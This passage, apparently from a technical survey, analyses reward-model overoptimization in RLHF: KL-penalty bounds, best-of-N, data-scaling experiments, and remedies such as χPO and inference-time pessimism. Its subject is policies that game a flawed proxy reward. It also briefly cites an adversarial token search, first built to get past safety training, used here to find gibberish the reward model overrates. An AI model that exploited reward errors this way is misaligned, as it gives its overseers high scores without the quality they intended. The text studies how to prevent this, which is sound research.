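A policy 10 nats from the reference policy can therefore put at most 11% of its probability on a set that had probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference policy. For a set that had probability 1/1,000, the right-hand side is above 1, so the formula sets no limit. A limit on KL divergence therefore restricts how much probability a policy can put on extremely rare kinds of response, but not on kinds that are merely uncommon.

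The coefficient can also be huge when the policy isn't exploiting the reward model's errors. If each token typically has probability 1/e, an ordinary answer of 100 tokens has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. A policy that learned to give one particular good answer 1% of the time would then have the coefficient of 10³⁹ calculated above. A large coefficient is a concern only if the policy has moved towards a class of responses that the reward model misjudges. If the reward model's error depends only on some feature, such as length, we can get a tighter bound by calculating the coefficient from the distribution of that feature alone.

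This makes a large difference in the earlier length example, where the proxy keeps rewarding length after readers stop benefiting from it. At the peak of gold reward, 6.25 nats from the reference policy, the coefficient is about 268,000 for length and substance together but 518 for length alone. The upper bound on growth in the gap between proxy and gold reward therefore falls from 293 to 13, compared with actual growth of 2.5.

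### The price of an unlikely response

So far we know only that someone could construct the strange policy. The tilted policy makes a response more likely only if its proxy reward is high enough. For the tilted policy to give the response with reference probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ 1% of the time, that response's proxy reward must be about 95λ higher than an ordinary response's, where λ is the strength of the KL penalty.

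Whenever proxy rewards lie between 0 and R, the tilted policy can make a response at most e^(R/λ) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) use this limit in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* to rule out policies that could not be optimal.

How much protection this gives depends on λ:

| Penalty strength λ | Lead in proxy reward needed for the e⁻¹⁰⁰ response | Limit on the density ratio, R = 1 | Limit on the density ratio, R = 10 |
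|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 148 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 10⁴³⁴ |
| 0.005 | 0.48 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 10⁸⁶⁹ |

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that a penalty of 0.2 was needed to eliminate overoptimization with a single proxy, while 0.01 was enough with cautious ensembles. Wang and colleagues used 0.005 in their main runs. These studies may not measure reward on the same scale, so the rows are only a rough guide. Still, with penalties of 0.01 or less, a reward lead of one point would be enough to offset the low probability of the e⁻¹⁰⁰ response, and the general limit is too large to exclude anything.

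The limit is itself a worst case, though. The tilted policy comes close to it only if nearly all of the reference policy's responses have the lowest possible proxy reward and a vanishingly small share have the highest. If we instead replace each proxy reward with its rank among the reference policy's responses, from 0 to 1, the largest density ratio is almost exactly 1/λ. With λ = 0.005, that is 200, compared with a limit of 7 × 10⁸⁶.

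Huang, Li and colleagues present KL regularisation as a benefit for coverage, which looks like support for the objection. Without a penalty, a policy that always gives the second-best response can be nearly optimal and yet never produce the best one, so its coverage of the optimal policy is infinitely bad. With a penalty, policies that always give one response are no longer near-optimal. They prove that, among policies satisfying the density-ratio limit,

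coverage coefficient of the optimum relative to π ≤ 1 + κ(e^(2R/λ)) · shortfall/λ.

The optimum here is the tilted policy for the gold reward, and the shortfall is how far π scores below it on the regularised objective. The function κ(x) = (x − 1)²/(x − 1 − log x) is close to x when x is large. With R = 1 and a shortfall of 0.01, the bound is 1.09 for λ = 1, about 1,100 for λ = 0.2, and about 10⁸⁷ for λ = 0.01, so it is informative only when the penalty is fairly strong.

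The lemma measures how well a candidate policy covers the ideal policy, which is useful when choosing a policy to collect new data. For overoptimization, we instead need to know how well the reference policy covers a policy trained on a faulty proxy.

Kwa and colleagues measured how improbable a high-reward response is under a base model. They searched for token strings that the Starling 7B reward model scores highly, using a method first developed to find text that gets past a model's safety training. The method repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best string had a reward of 2.24, against a base reward of −0.33 for Llama 2-chat. (The paper omits the minus sign, but its result is correct only with it.) The string's log-probability under Llama 2-chat was −1,339.7.

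A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only 0.026 in proxy reward. With the same KL divergence, a policy could sample only from the one in 630,000 Llama responses with the highest proxy reward. If the scores are roughly normal, as they appeared to be for text Llama generated, this would raise the average proxy reward by nearly five standard deviations.

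The tilted policy would produce the string 1% of the time only if λ were below about 0.002. Even then, it would give more probability to any ordinary response with an equal or higher score. This is good evidence for the objection in the case of gibberish, but it is less informative about fluent responses that the reward model overrates. The search maximised reward without regard to probability, so it did not favour strings that a policy could produce with little KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also say that a stronger search might find much higher rewards, in which case their heavy-tail theorems could apply.

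### Declines without remote responses

Best-of-N is a useful test of the objection because it can make a response at most N times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The density of the selected response at quantile u of the proxy's ranking is N·u^(N−1), which never exceeds N. Even with N = 60,000, a response with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference policy would be selected with a probability of at most about e⁻⁸⁹. Yet gold reward declined under best-of-N in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, and accuracy fell below the base model's in some of the mathematics experiments with N up to 8,192. Best-of-N chose each response from at most N samples of the reference policy, so overoptimization doesn't require extremal responses.

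Best-of-N is very close to a KL-regularised policy. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof by Yang and colleagues that best-of-N asymptotically optimises a KL-constrained objective. If we use ranks as rewards again, u^(N−1) is almost the same as e^(−(N−1)(1−u)) near the top of the ranking, so best-of-N behaves like a tilted policy with penalty strength 1/(N − 1). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* finds that a variant with a random number of draws comes within 0.007 nats of the optimal trade-off. The declines under best-of-N are therefore strong evidence that a policy can be almost optimal for a KL-regularised objective, stay on responses the reference policy gives, and still overoptimize. The tilted policy for raw proxy scores may behave differently, because ranks discard the size of the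 differences between scores.

An example by Huang, Zhan and colleagues has the same feature. With 1,000 preference pairs, its reference policy gives a safe response, with gold reward 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/2,000, one with gold reward 1 and the other with gold reward 0. The rest of the time, it gives a response with gold reward 0. The reward model captures all of this except which rare response has gold reward 1.

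There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, which then can't settle the matter. If the reward model picks the wrong one, the tilted policy does this:

| Penalty strength λ | KL divergence (nats) | Probability of the bad rare response | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| 0.145 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 0.072 | 3.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
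| 0.05 | 7.1 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

Gold reward rises and then falls far below its starting level because of a response with a reference probability of one in 2,000. The probability of the safe response, which does appear in the data, drops from 50% to 4% in the last row. Huang, Zhan and colleagues connect this to the observation that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses can fall during real DPO runs.

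They also say that no penalty strength gives DPO a good trade-off in this example, but the table contradicts that, since at λ = 0.145 the policy comes within 0.03 of the safe response's reward. In general, setting λ to 1/log n, where n is the number of pairs, gives a regret of about 1/√n, the same rate they prove for their own method. They rely on a more elaborate construction in an appendix to extend the failure to every penalty strength.

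The example also depends on an adversary to break the tie between the two rare responses. If a coin toss broke it instead, the average gold reward would rise towards 0.5 as the penalty weakened and would never fall. So the example shows that a KL-regularised policy can easily reach harmful errors, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce such errors.

### What the penalty does in training

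The penalty might work better or worse in training than at the exact optimum. Gao and colleagues tested this with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each and several penalty strengths. At any given KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much like stopping training early.

This partly supports the objection, because a penalty that stops a policy before its gold reward peaks does prevent a decline. But at a given KL divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward and no measurable improvement in gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider. We would expect this if the penalty moves training closer to the tilted policy, which has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence. Without the penalty, some of a run's KL divergence comes from changes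 that don't affect the proxy.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also note that PPO's built-in limit on each update slows the growth of KL divergence. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they don't know why.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from theory. KL regularisation narrows the set of policies but still maximises a faulty proxy, so the paper describes it as "a last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the reward. Kwa and colleagues go further, arguing that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has, since real reward errors probably depend on response quality.

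How far a trained policy moves from the reference policy seems to depend more on the KL penalty than on the algorithm. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with an alternative that learns the value of each token, training both on summaries and assistant dialogues at a range of penalty strengths. The two algorithms reached very similar combinations of reward-model score and KL divergence. Reward-model score is only a proxy, so this result doesn't show whether the policies were equally good.

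Trained policies can also fail to reach the tilted policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a policy's shortfall on the regularised objective equals λ times its KL divergence from the tilted policy. With λ = 0.01, a policy can be one nat from the optimum and lose only 0.01 in the objective. The policy with the strange e⁻¹⁰⁰ response was less than a nat from its reference policy. When the penalty is weak, the training objective therefore hardly distinguishes the tilted policy from one that occasionally does something bizarre. This calculation gives no reason to expect training to move towards the bizarre policy, but the objective would do little to correct it.

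A more systematic departure is *mode collapse*, in which the policy's responses become less varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. The ideal policy would give only valid outputs and keep their relative probabilities under the reference policy. The paper argues that a language model often can't represent this policy, and that training with a weak KL penalty will then favour a narrow set of reliably valid outputs. For example, with a penalty weight of λ = 0.01, raising validity from 98% to 100% offsets 2 nats of extra KL divergence, which is enough for the policy to concentrate on outputs that had only 14% of the reference policy's probability on valid outputs. The paper calls this a qualitative prediction.

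A collapse of this kind can happen without any response that is unlikely under the reference policy. It adds little to the usual KL divergence, which averages over the new policy's responses and so is barely affected by those that have disappeared. *ARMOR* (2026) therefore also tracks the divergence in the other direction, which averages over the reference policy's responses and becomes large when the new policy stops producing common ones. It studies continued reinforcement learning from the point where overoptimization emerges, with the best policy so far as the reference. By the table of density ratios, a penalty of 1.0 would give good coverage if rewards had a range of about one, but in this experiment it discouraged every deviation so strongly that training stagnated.

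A policy's behaviour alone doesn't show why it became narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the loss of diversity that the objective would cause at its exact optimum from the loss caused by limited data, limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation. It proposes this distinction as a way to account for the loss, but doesn't measure either part.

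Sometimes the code doesn't implement the intended KL penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) examines several implementations that differentiate an estimate of the KL divergence as a loss. Their average gradient is not the gradient of the intended penalty. One popular version still regularises the policy, but only incidentally, and according to the paper the effect is generally undesirable when KL divergence is high. Such a penalty could therefore fail when it matters most, after the policy has moved far from the reference policy.

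Some developers have dropped the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance, and that recent training recipes omit it for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as a check of the final answer. They warn that omitting it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model or a language-model judge. In one of their runs, a 0.5B-parameter Qwen2.5 policy was trained on grade-school mathematics with a 1.5B-parameter judge, and the true reward collapsed even though the judge could see the correct answers.

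Ackermann and colleagues suggest steering the policy towards flat regions of the proxy reward instead of controlling its distance from the reference policy. They argue that hacked responses often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. If quality changes smoothly, a sharp peak must be an error. They steer the policy by penalising the size of the training gradient, and report that this worked better than a KL penalty across their experiments. They also found that changing the KL penalty's reference policy during training led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate.

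Their proof assumes continuous responses and a Gaussian policy, neither of which describes a language model. It also doesn't cover broad regions where the reward model is wrong, as when it gives a steady bonus for length. A policy can enter such a region through responses that the reference policy already gives. In the length example, gold reward peaks when the average response is 2.5 standard deviations longer than the reference average, and about one in 160 responses from the reference policy is at least that long.

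## Does the loss persist as preference data grow?

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a reward model's errors, whereas more preference data might remove them. *Estimation error* comes from limited or noisy data and shrinks as more data are collected. *Misspecification error* remains even with unlimited data, either because no reward model of the chosen kind equals the gold reward or because the feedback is biased. The worst-case lower bound for best-of-N takes the size of the error as given, so it applies to both kinds, but only misspecification error would keep causing a loss with plentiful data.

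In the earlier length example, gold reward is q + s − 0.4s², where q is substance and s is length. If the reward model can only add a multiple of q to a multiple of s, its best fit in mean squared error is q + s, apart from a constant, even with unlimited data from the reference policy. Gold reward under the tilted policy therefore still rises and then falls as optimization increases. If the reward model can also include a multiple of s², it learns that multiple with enough data. Even an estimate of −0.1 instead of −0.4 removes the decline, provided the other two multiples are right.

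One test is to keep the reward model's size fixed, add preference comparisons, and record the highest gold reward that optimisation reaches. If misspecification drives the measured curves, this peak should level off below what a perfect proxy would achieve, whereas if estimation error drives them, it should keep rising towards that level. The benchmark is a perfect proxy because best-of-N itself limits the gain. With normally distributed gold rewards and N = 8,192, even a perfect proxy gains only 3.8 standard deviations.

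### Overoptimization from sparse data alone

Estimation error can cause overoptimization without any misspecification. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows this with an example of three responses whose gold rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The reward model stores a separate number for each response, so it can represent the gold reward exactly. Suppose the data contain 1,000 comparisons between the first two responses and a single comparison between the first and the third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response wins that single comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the training loss keeps falling as the third response's reward rises, so training pushes that reward towards infinity. A policy optimised hard enough against this reward model always gives the third response, whose gold reward is 0.

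Zhu and colleagues call poor handling of such unevenly covered data the root cause of overoptimization, though they concede that bias may also contribute. They prove that for a fixed problem and way of choosing comparisons, the learned rewards converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows. Yet for every n there is a three-response problem in which the fully optimised policy has at least a 9% chance of losing the full point of reward. In that problem, each comparison involves the third response with probability 1/n. The data contain exactly one such comparison about 37% of the time, and the third response wins it 27% of the time, so the chance of both is about 10%. The problem changes with n, just as the problem in the best-of-N lower bound changes with N.

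For language models, a plateau in the loss is hard to interpret because some features are rare in the preference data. If a feature occurs in one of every 10,000 responses from the reference policy, only about 20 of 100,000 comparisons will include it. The reward model may keep misjudging that feature with any amount of data a developer could afford, even though unlimited data would correct it.

### The 2022 data sweeps

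Gao and colleagues varied both the number of comparisons and the size of the proxy. For best-of-N, they trained proxies at every combination of size and data. For reinforcement learning, they varied only the data and kept the proxy at 12 million parameters. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance, and more data hardly helped. Above that, all improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. More data also led to higher gold reward and less overoptimization, though the team found no simple law for the trend.

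The proxies trained on small datasets might have had too few training steps, so the team tried repeating the data. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave no more gold reward than one pass, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons gave substantially more. The validation loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000, compared with 0.693 for a model that guesses. The proxies were therefore limited by the amount of data rather than the number of training steps. Larger proxies didn't need much less data than small ones to get past the threshold, but this contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and the team warned that it might be an artefact of their setup.

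The researchers also proposed that two reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. Plotting validation loss against gold reward at N = 1,000 gave weak evidence for this. If this is true, a small proxy trained on plentiful data would overoptimize just as much as a large one trained on little data, provided their losses were equal. But the rule probably doesn't extend to different kinds of reward model, because the reasoning judges that Raychev and colleagues trained were more accurate than the others and still led to lower peaks.

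These sweeps can't separate error caused by limited data from error caused by limited capacity, because both were present. The labels contained no noise, but 90,000 comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. Larger proxies had a smaller β, but this doesn't show which limit mattered more, because a larger model can represent more and also learns faster from the same comparisons.

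Earlier work with human labels leaves the same ambiguity. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), doubling the training data raised a reward model's validation accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. At those rates, matching the gain from doubling the model's size would take roughly three times as much data.

### A theoretical law for data

Aouad and colleagues supply the law that was missing in 2022. In their model, responses have independent Gaussian gold rewards with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The training data consist of M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. A policy may use these data in any way, as long as its average KL divergence from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards is at most K. Then

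gain in gold reward ≤ σ√( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limit in K, σ√(2K), is the one that the entropy inequality gave earlier.

The limit in M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data reveal nothing about the rest, whose expected reward stays at the overall mean. Any gain must come from responses that are both relevant and in the data, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Let Z be how far the best of them lies above the mean, or zero if none does. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t·excess) over these responses, where a response's excess is its reward minus the mean. Each term in the sum averages e^(t²σ²/2), so

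E[e^(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. Minimizing the right-hand side over t gives E[Z] ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

This limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If p is 0.005, increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, doubles the limit from 2.0 to 4.0 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues show that the limit is nearly attainable. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them all with at most M comparisons. The policy then draws a random subset of about e^K relevant responses from these and gives the highest-ranked one. Its gain is proportional to σ√min{K, log(p√(2M))}. Since log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit for large budgets. The same law holds for noisy Bradley–Terry labels if responses are ranked by the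 share of their comparisons they win.

The practical advice is to let K grow like log(pM). For best-of-N, this means letting N grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The predicted curve levels off without falling because the proxy in this construction is the *posterior mean*, the expected gold reward of a response given the data. For any policy based on those data, the average posterior mean equals the average gold reward, so the proxy and gold curves coincide. Stronger optimisation never lowers the proxy curve, so it can't lower the gold curve either.

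Real reward models don't work this way. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a single lucky win makes a response's learned reward infinite. By contrast, if two responses have independent standard normal rewards and one wins a Bradley–Terry comparison, its posterior mean rises by only a little over a third of a standard deviation. The model also assumes the correct prior over rewards, which a posterior mean requires, so the construction has no misspecification error, and estimation error only causes missed opportunities.

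### What 300,000 comparisons showed

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 4B Qwen3 model to sample 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They formed 300 pairs per prompt and labeled the pairs with their 70B gold model. They then trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest average gold reward that best-of-N or the tilted policy reached on the test prompts, with N up to 8,192. In some runs they drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

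They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to ten dataset sizes. For the tilted policy, four of the settings gave these values of R²:

| Proxy size | Labels | f = √log M | f = log M | f = √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4B | Noiseless | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

Peak gold reward clearly grows far more slowly than √M. The evidence that it grows as √log M rather than log M is much weaker, because the two functions have nearly the same shape for M between 600 and 300,000. Even if the gains followed √log M perfectly, a fit in log M would have an R² of about 0.998. For the 0.6B proxy, the paired tests showed no significant difference between the two fits, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. With noiseless labels, the tests favoured √log M for the two larger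 proxies.

All the fitted forms grow without limit, so comparing them can't reveal a plateau. Detecting one would require adding a form that levels off and checking whether it fits better. Under the √log M law, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons should add about 9% of the total rise since 600 comparisons. If misspecification had already set the limit, the doubling should add nothing.

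The fits don't support the idea that capacity was limiting the 0.6B proxy. If capacity were the limit, the smaller proxies' gains should flatten first, but the larger proxies' gains seem to have flattened sooner. √M, which bends the least of the three forms in the table, fits worse as the proxies get larger, and √log M fits significantly better than log M only for the larger proxies. Larger models may learn more from the first few comparisons and so have less left to gain, or the cap on N may be limiting their gains.

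The effect of M itself is uncertain because the number of prompts and the number of updates grew with it. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts. Each proxy also trained for a single pass in batches of 600, so it received one update at M = 600 and 500 at M = 300,000. Gao and colleagues ran a control with repeated passes over the data, which suggests that extra updates don't help much, but it used only 2,000 comparisons.

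The link between theory and experiment is also looser than the fit suggests. None of the responses to the test prompts appeared in the training comparisons, so p, taken literally, is zero and the theory allows no gain. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylised measure of how well preferences generalise across prompts, but the model doesn't explain why generalisation should behave like overlap between sets of responses. The gold rewards weren't exactly normal either. Their distributions had longer tails on the low side in the four prompts the team examined.

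Finally, the experiment didn't train any policy by reinforcement learning. The tilted policies only reweighted 8,192 sampled responses, so their KL divergence couldn't exceed 9 nats and they couldn't produce responses outside the sample. Aouad and colleagues leave trained policies and human preferences to future work.

### More data with trained policies

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how the performance of policies trained by reinforcement learning changes with the amount of preference data. They used 9B Gemma models and simulated human choices with a much larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the standard offline procedure, they collected choices between the starting policy's responses, fitted a reward model once, trained a policy against it, and kept the best checkpoint. The policy's win rate over the starting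 model improved with the number of choices, up to 200,000.

An online version matched that result with fewer than 20,000 choices. It kept updating both models and asked about the pairs on which its reward estimates disagreed most. The reward models had nearly the same number of parameters, so capacity alone can't have limited the offline policy's performance.

Asghari and colleagues project that their method with a million choices would match offline training with a billion. The projection uses the formula 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b) for the win rate after n choices, which approaches 1 as n grows. A misspecified reward model would make the win rate level off below 1, as would any limit on how strongly the simulator can prefer one response to another. The formula assumes the win rate has no ceiling below 1, so the projection is not evidence against one.

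*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* separates the effect of the amount of preference data from the effect of its source. Each of its four rounds collected new comparisons on 1,000 prompts, using responses from the latest policy. In the first round, gold reward fell below its starting level beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even when the reward model trained only on the newest comparisons, and so had no more data than in the first round. Training on comparisons of the latest policy's responses was therefore enough to prevent the collapse, though combining the data from all rounds improved the results further.

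Fresh comparisons can also help a misspecified reward model, so their benefit doesn't show that the original errors were estimation errors. In the length example, suppose the reward model that can fit only straight lines trains on responses that average 2.5 standard deviations above the usual length. Its best slope for length changes from +1 to −1, and the policy stops making answers longer. The reward model still can't represent the gold reward, but its error is now small on the responses the policy produces. A test of misspecification therefore has to keep the source of the comparisons fixed while their number grows. The overoptimization that remained after four rounds could also come from either misspecification or estimation error. The proxies had at most 160 million parameters, against 7 billion for the gold model, and their roughly 4,000 comparisons were not far above the threshold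 that Gao and colleagues found.

The largest data sweep used human votes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B to 72B parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, and tracked their loss on other preference datasets. The results differed by type of test:

- On pairs where one response contained a planted error or was fluent but off-topic, the loss fell as a power law at every model size. The researchers suggest that the weaknesses policies exploit may come from too little training data.
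- On questions with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and code, larger models kept improving on more of the tests, while smaller models improved little or not at all.
- On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no clear trend at any size. The researchers attribute this partly to style, since their models became more neutral about length and richness while some of the test annotators favoured them.

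These are the patterns we would expect from estimation error, limited capacity and a mismatch between two groups of judges, respectively, so all three can occur in one reward model. But the tests used fixed pairs of responses, so they didn't measure how much loss each kind of error causes under optimisation.

More data clearly removes a substantial part of the loss. Peak gold reward was still rising at 300,000 comparisons with a 0.6B proxy, so misspecification can't be the only thing limiting it at the data sizes common in this research. It is unknown how much loss would remain if data kept growing. Every synthetic experiment with language models described here used a gold model larger than any of its proxies, and none established that more data had stopped helping.

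### An experiment that would separate the errors

Since a gold model can label comparisons cheaply, researchers could run the missing experiment. They would fine-tune a 4B language model on human preferences and use it as the gold reward. The proxies would include smaller models and, as a control, a copy of the 4B model from before fine-tuning. The control can represent the gold reward exactly, so it has no misspecification error. The researchers would draw all comparisons from one reference policy, train every proxy until its validation loss stopped improving, and vary the number of prompts separately from the number of comparisons per prompt.

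For each proxy they would measure the whole gold-reward curve, under best-of-N to at least 10 nats and under reinforcement learning. The drop from the peak to some fixed KL divergence could then be fitted as

drop = D + c·M^(−γ),

where D is the part that remains with unlimited data. The peak's shortfall from that of a perfect proxy could be fitted in the same way. The results would point to different causes:

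| Drop once more data stop helping | Likely cause of the original decline |
|---|---|
| Disappears for every proxy | Estimation error |
| Remains for small proxies, disappears for the control | Limited capacity |
| Remains for the control too | Responses too rare for the data to cover, or training that misses the best reward model |

A proxy whose labels come from the gold model itself can't suffer from biased feedback, so the design needs an added bias. The researchers could add a length bonus to the scores that decide the labels, but not to the gold reward used for grading. With more comparisons, the proxies would then learn the bonus more accurately, and the resulting loss should remain or grow.

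## Do remedies derived from the theory work, and what does that show?

Researchers can test a remedy without separating the two kinds of error. Several teams have used the theory of coverage and reward error to design new training or sampling methods, and they report that these reduce or remove the decline in gold reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues favour the explanation that existing algorithms use preference data badly, rather than that the data contain too little information for any algorithm to avoid overoptimization. An algorithm that did better with the same data would support their explanation.

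It's less clear that the success of such an algorithm would confirm the theory's account of the cause. If gold reward rises and then falls for any reason, a method that moves the policy less far will avoid some of the fall. A remedy supports the coverage theory in particular only if it does better than stopping early.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

DPO gets its loss by solving the formula for the tilted policy for the reward. The method of Huang, Zhan and colleagues, *chi-squared preference optimization* (χPO), does the same with a different penalty. Suppose the objective is

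E[r̂] − λ · E_ref[ f(π/π_ref) ],

where f is a convex function. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so

r̂(x, y) = λ · f′(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt.

With f(z) = z log z, the penalty is the KL divergence and this equation leads to DPO. χPO uses f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, whose derivative is z + log z, so it replaces the logarithm of the density ratio in DPO's loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also clip the difference between the two implied rewards so that extreme ratios can't dominate the loss.

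The implied penalty is λ times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. The KL term is included because under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy may give some responses zero probability, which makes it impossible to recover their rewards from the policy. Any positive weight on the KL term avoids this.

When the ratio is large, it is much larger than its logarithm, so a response's probability grows roughly in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no response can be more than 1 + R/λ times as likely as under the reference policy. With R = 1 and λ = 0.005, the limit is 201, compared with 7 × 10⁸⁶ for the tilted policy.

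The proof sets this penalty, which is about λC/2, against the Cauchy–Schwarz ceiling of √(C·ε²). Whatever the value of C, the ceiling exceeds the penalty by at most ε²/(2λ). This leads to the guarantee that, up to constants,

regret ≤ √(C*·ε²) + λ·C* + ε²/λ,

where C* is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy. A weak penalty makes the last term large, which is the cost of overoptimization. A strong one makes the middle term large, because the policy then stays too close to the reference policy. The best choice, λ = ε/√C*, gives a regret of about √(C*·ε²). Poor coverage of other policies no longer matters.

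The constants are very large, though. In the full theorem, ε² falls in proportion to 1/n for n comparisons, but the regret bound also contains a factor of e^(2R). If rewards range over 5 points (R = 5), the bound doesn't fall below the full reward range until n passes about half a billion, even with perfect coverage and a tiny class of models. Huang, Zhan and colleagues explain that this factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model and appears in all earlier work. A response that is 5 points worse wins only 0.7% of its comparisons, so the data contain little information about how much worse it is. Experiments can therefore test whether the method helps, but no feasible experiment can check the guarantee's numbers.

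For their experiment they fine-tuned a 1B Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. These are the average win rates over three random seeds, with standard errors:

| Penalty strength λ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
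| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

χPO did better in every row, and with the weaker penalty it kept working while DPO collapsed. Huang, Zhan and colleagues describe it as robust over two orders of magnitude of λ, although the two values in their table differ by a factor of ten.

χPO is not immune to the decline. With λ = 0.05, its win rate fell by 8.5 points between the first pass and the fourth. After four passes the weaker penalty also gave the better result, whereas the ε²/λ term would lead one to expect the opposite. That difference is only about two standard errors, so it could be chance. But the guarantee describes the policy that fits the loss best, and it doesn't explain why training for longer should make that policy worse.

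### Inference-time pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues apply the same idea without training the language model. Their method, *inference-time pessimism*, aims to sample from the exact optimum of an objective with only the chi-squared penalty:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{ (r̂(x, y) − c)/λ, 0 }.

Here c is a cut-off chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses with a proxy reward below c are never selected, and above c the weight rises linearly with the proxy reward.

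The algorithm draws N responses from the reference policy and uses their scores to estimate c. It then goes through the responses in order, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. The probabilities are scaled so that a response with the highest possible score is always accepted. This takes about (R − c)/λ draws on average, where R is the maximum reward. The same procedure for the tilted policy could need as many as e^(R/λ) draws.

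Inference-time pessimism thus sets the number of draws and the strength of the penalty separately, whereas in best-of-N, N controls both. Its regret bound has the same three terms as the one for χPO and holds for every sufficiently large N. Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret much below √(C*·ε²). Inference-time pessimism reaches this limit, while best-of-N has a worst-case regret proportional to ε^(2/3) even with the best possible N. For a typical error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the regret is about 0.22 for best-of-N and 0.1 for inference-time pessimism.

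In the experiments, they capped both methods at 8,192 responses per question. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the base model on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), for the smallest and the largest of the four reward models:

| Base model | Smallest: best-of-N | Smallest: pessimism | Largest: best-of-N | Largest: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
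| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
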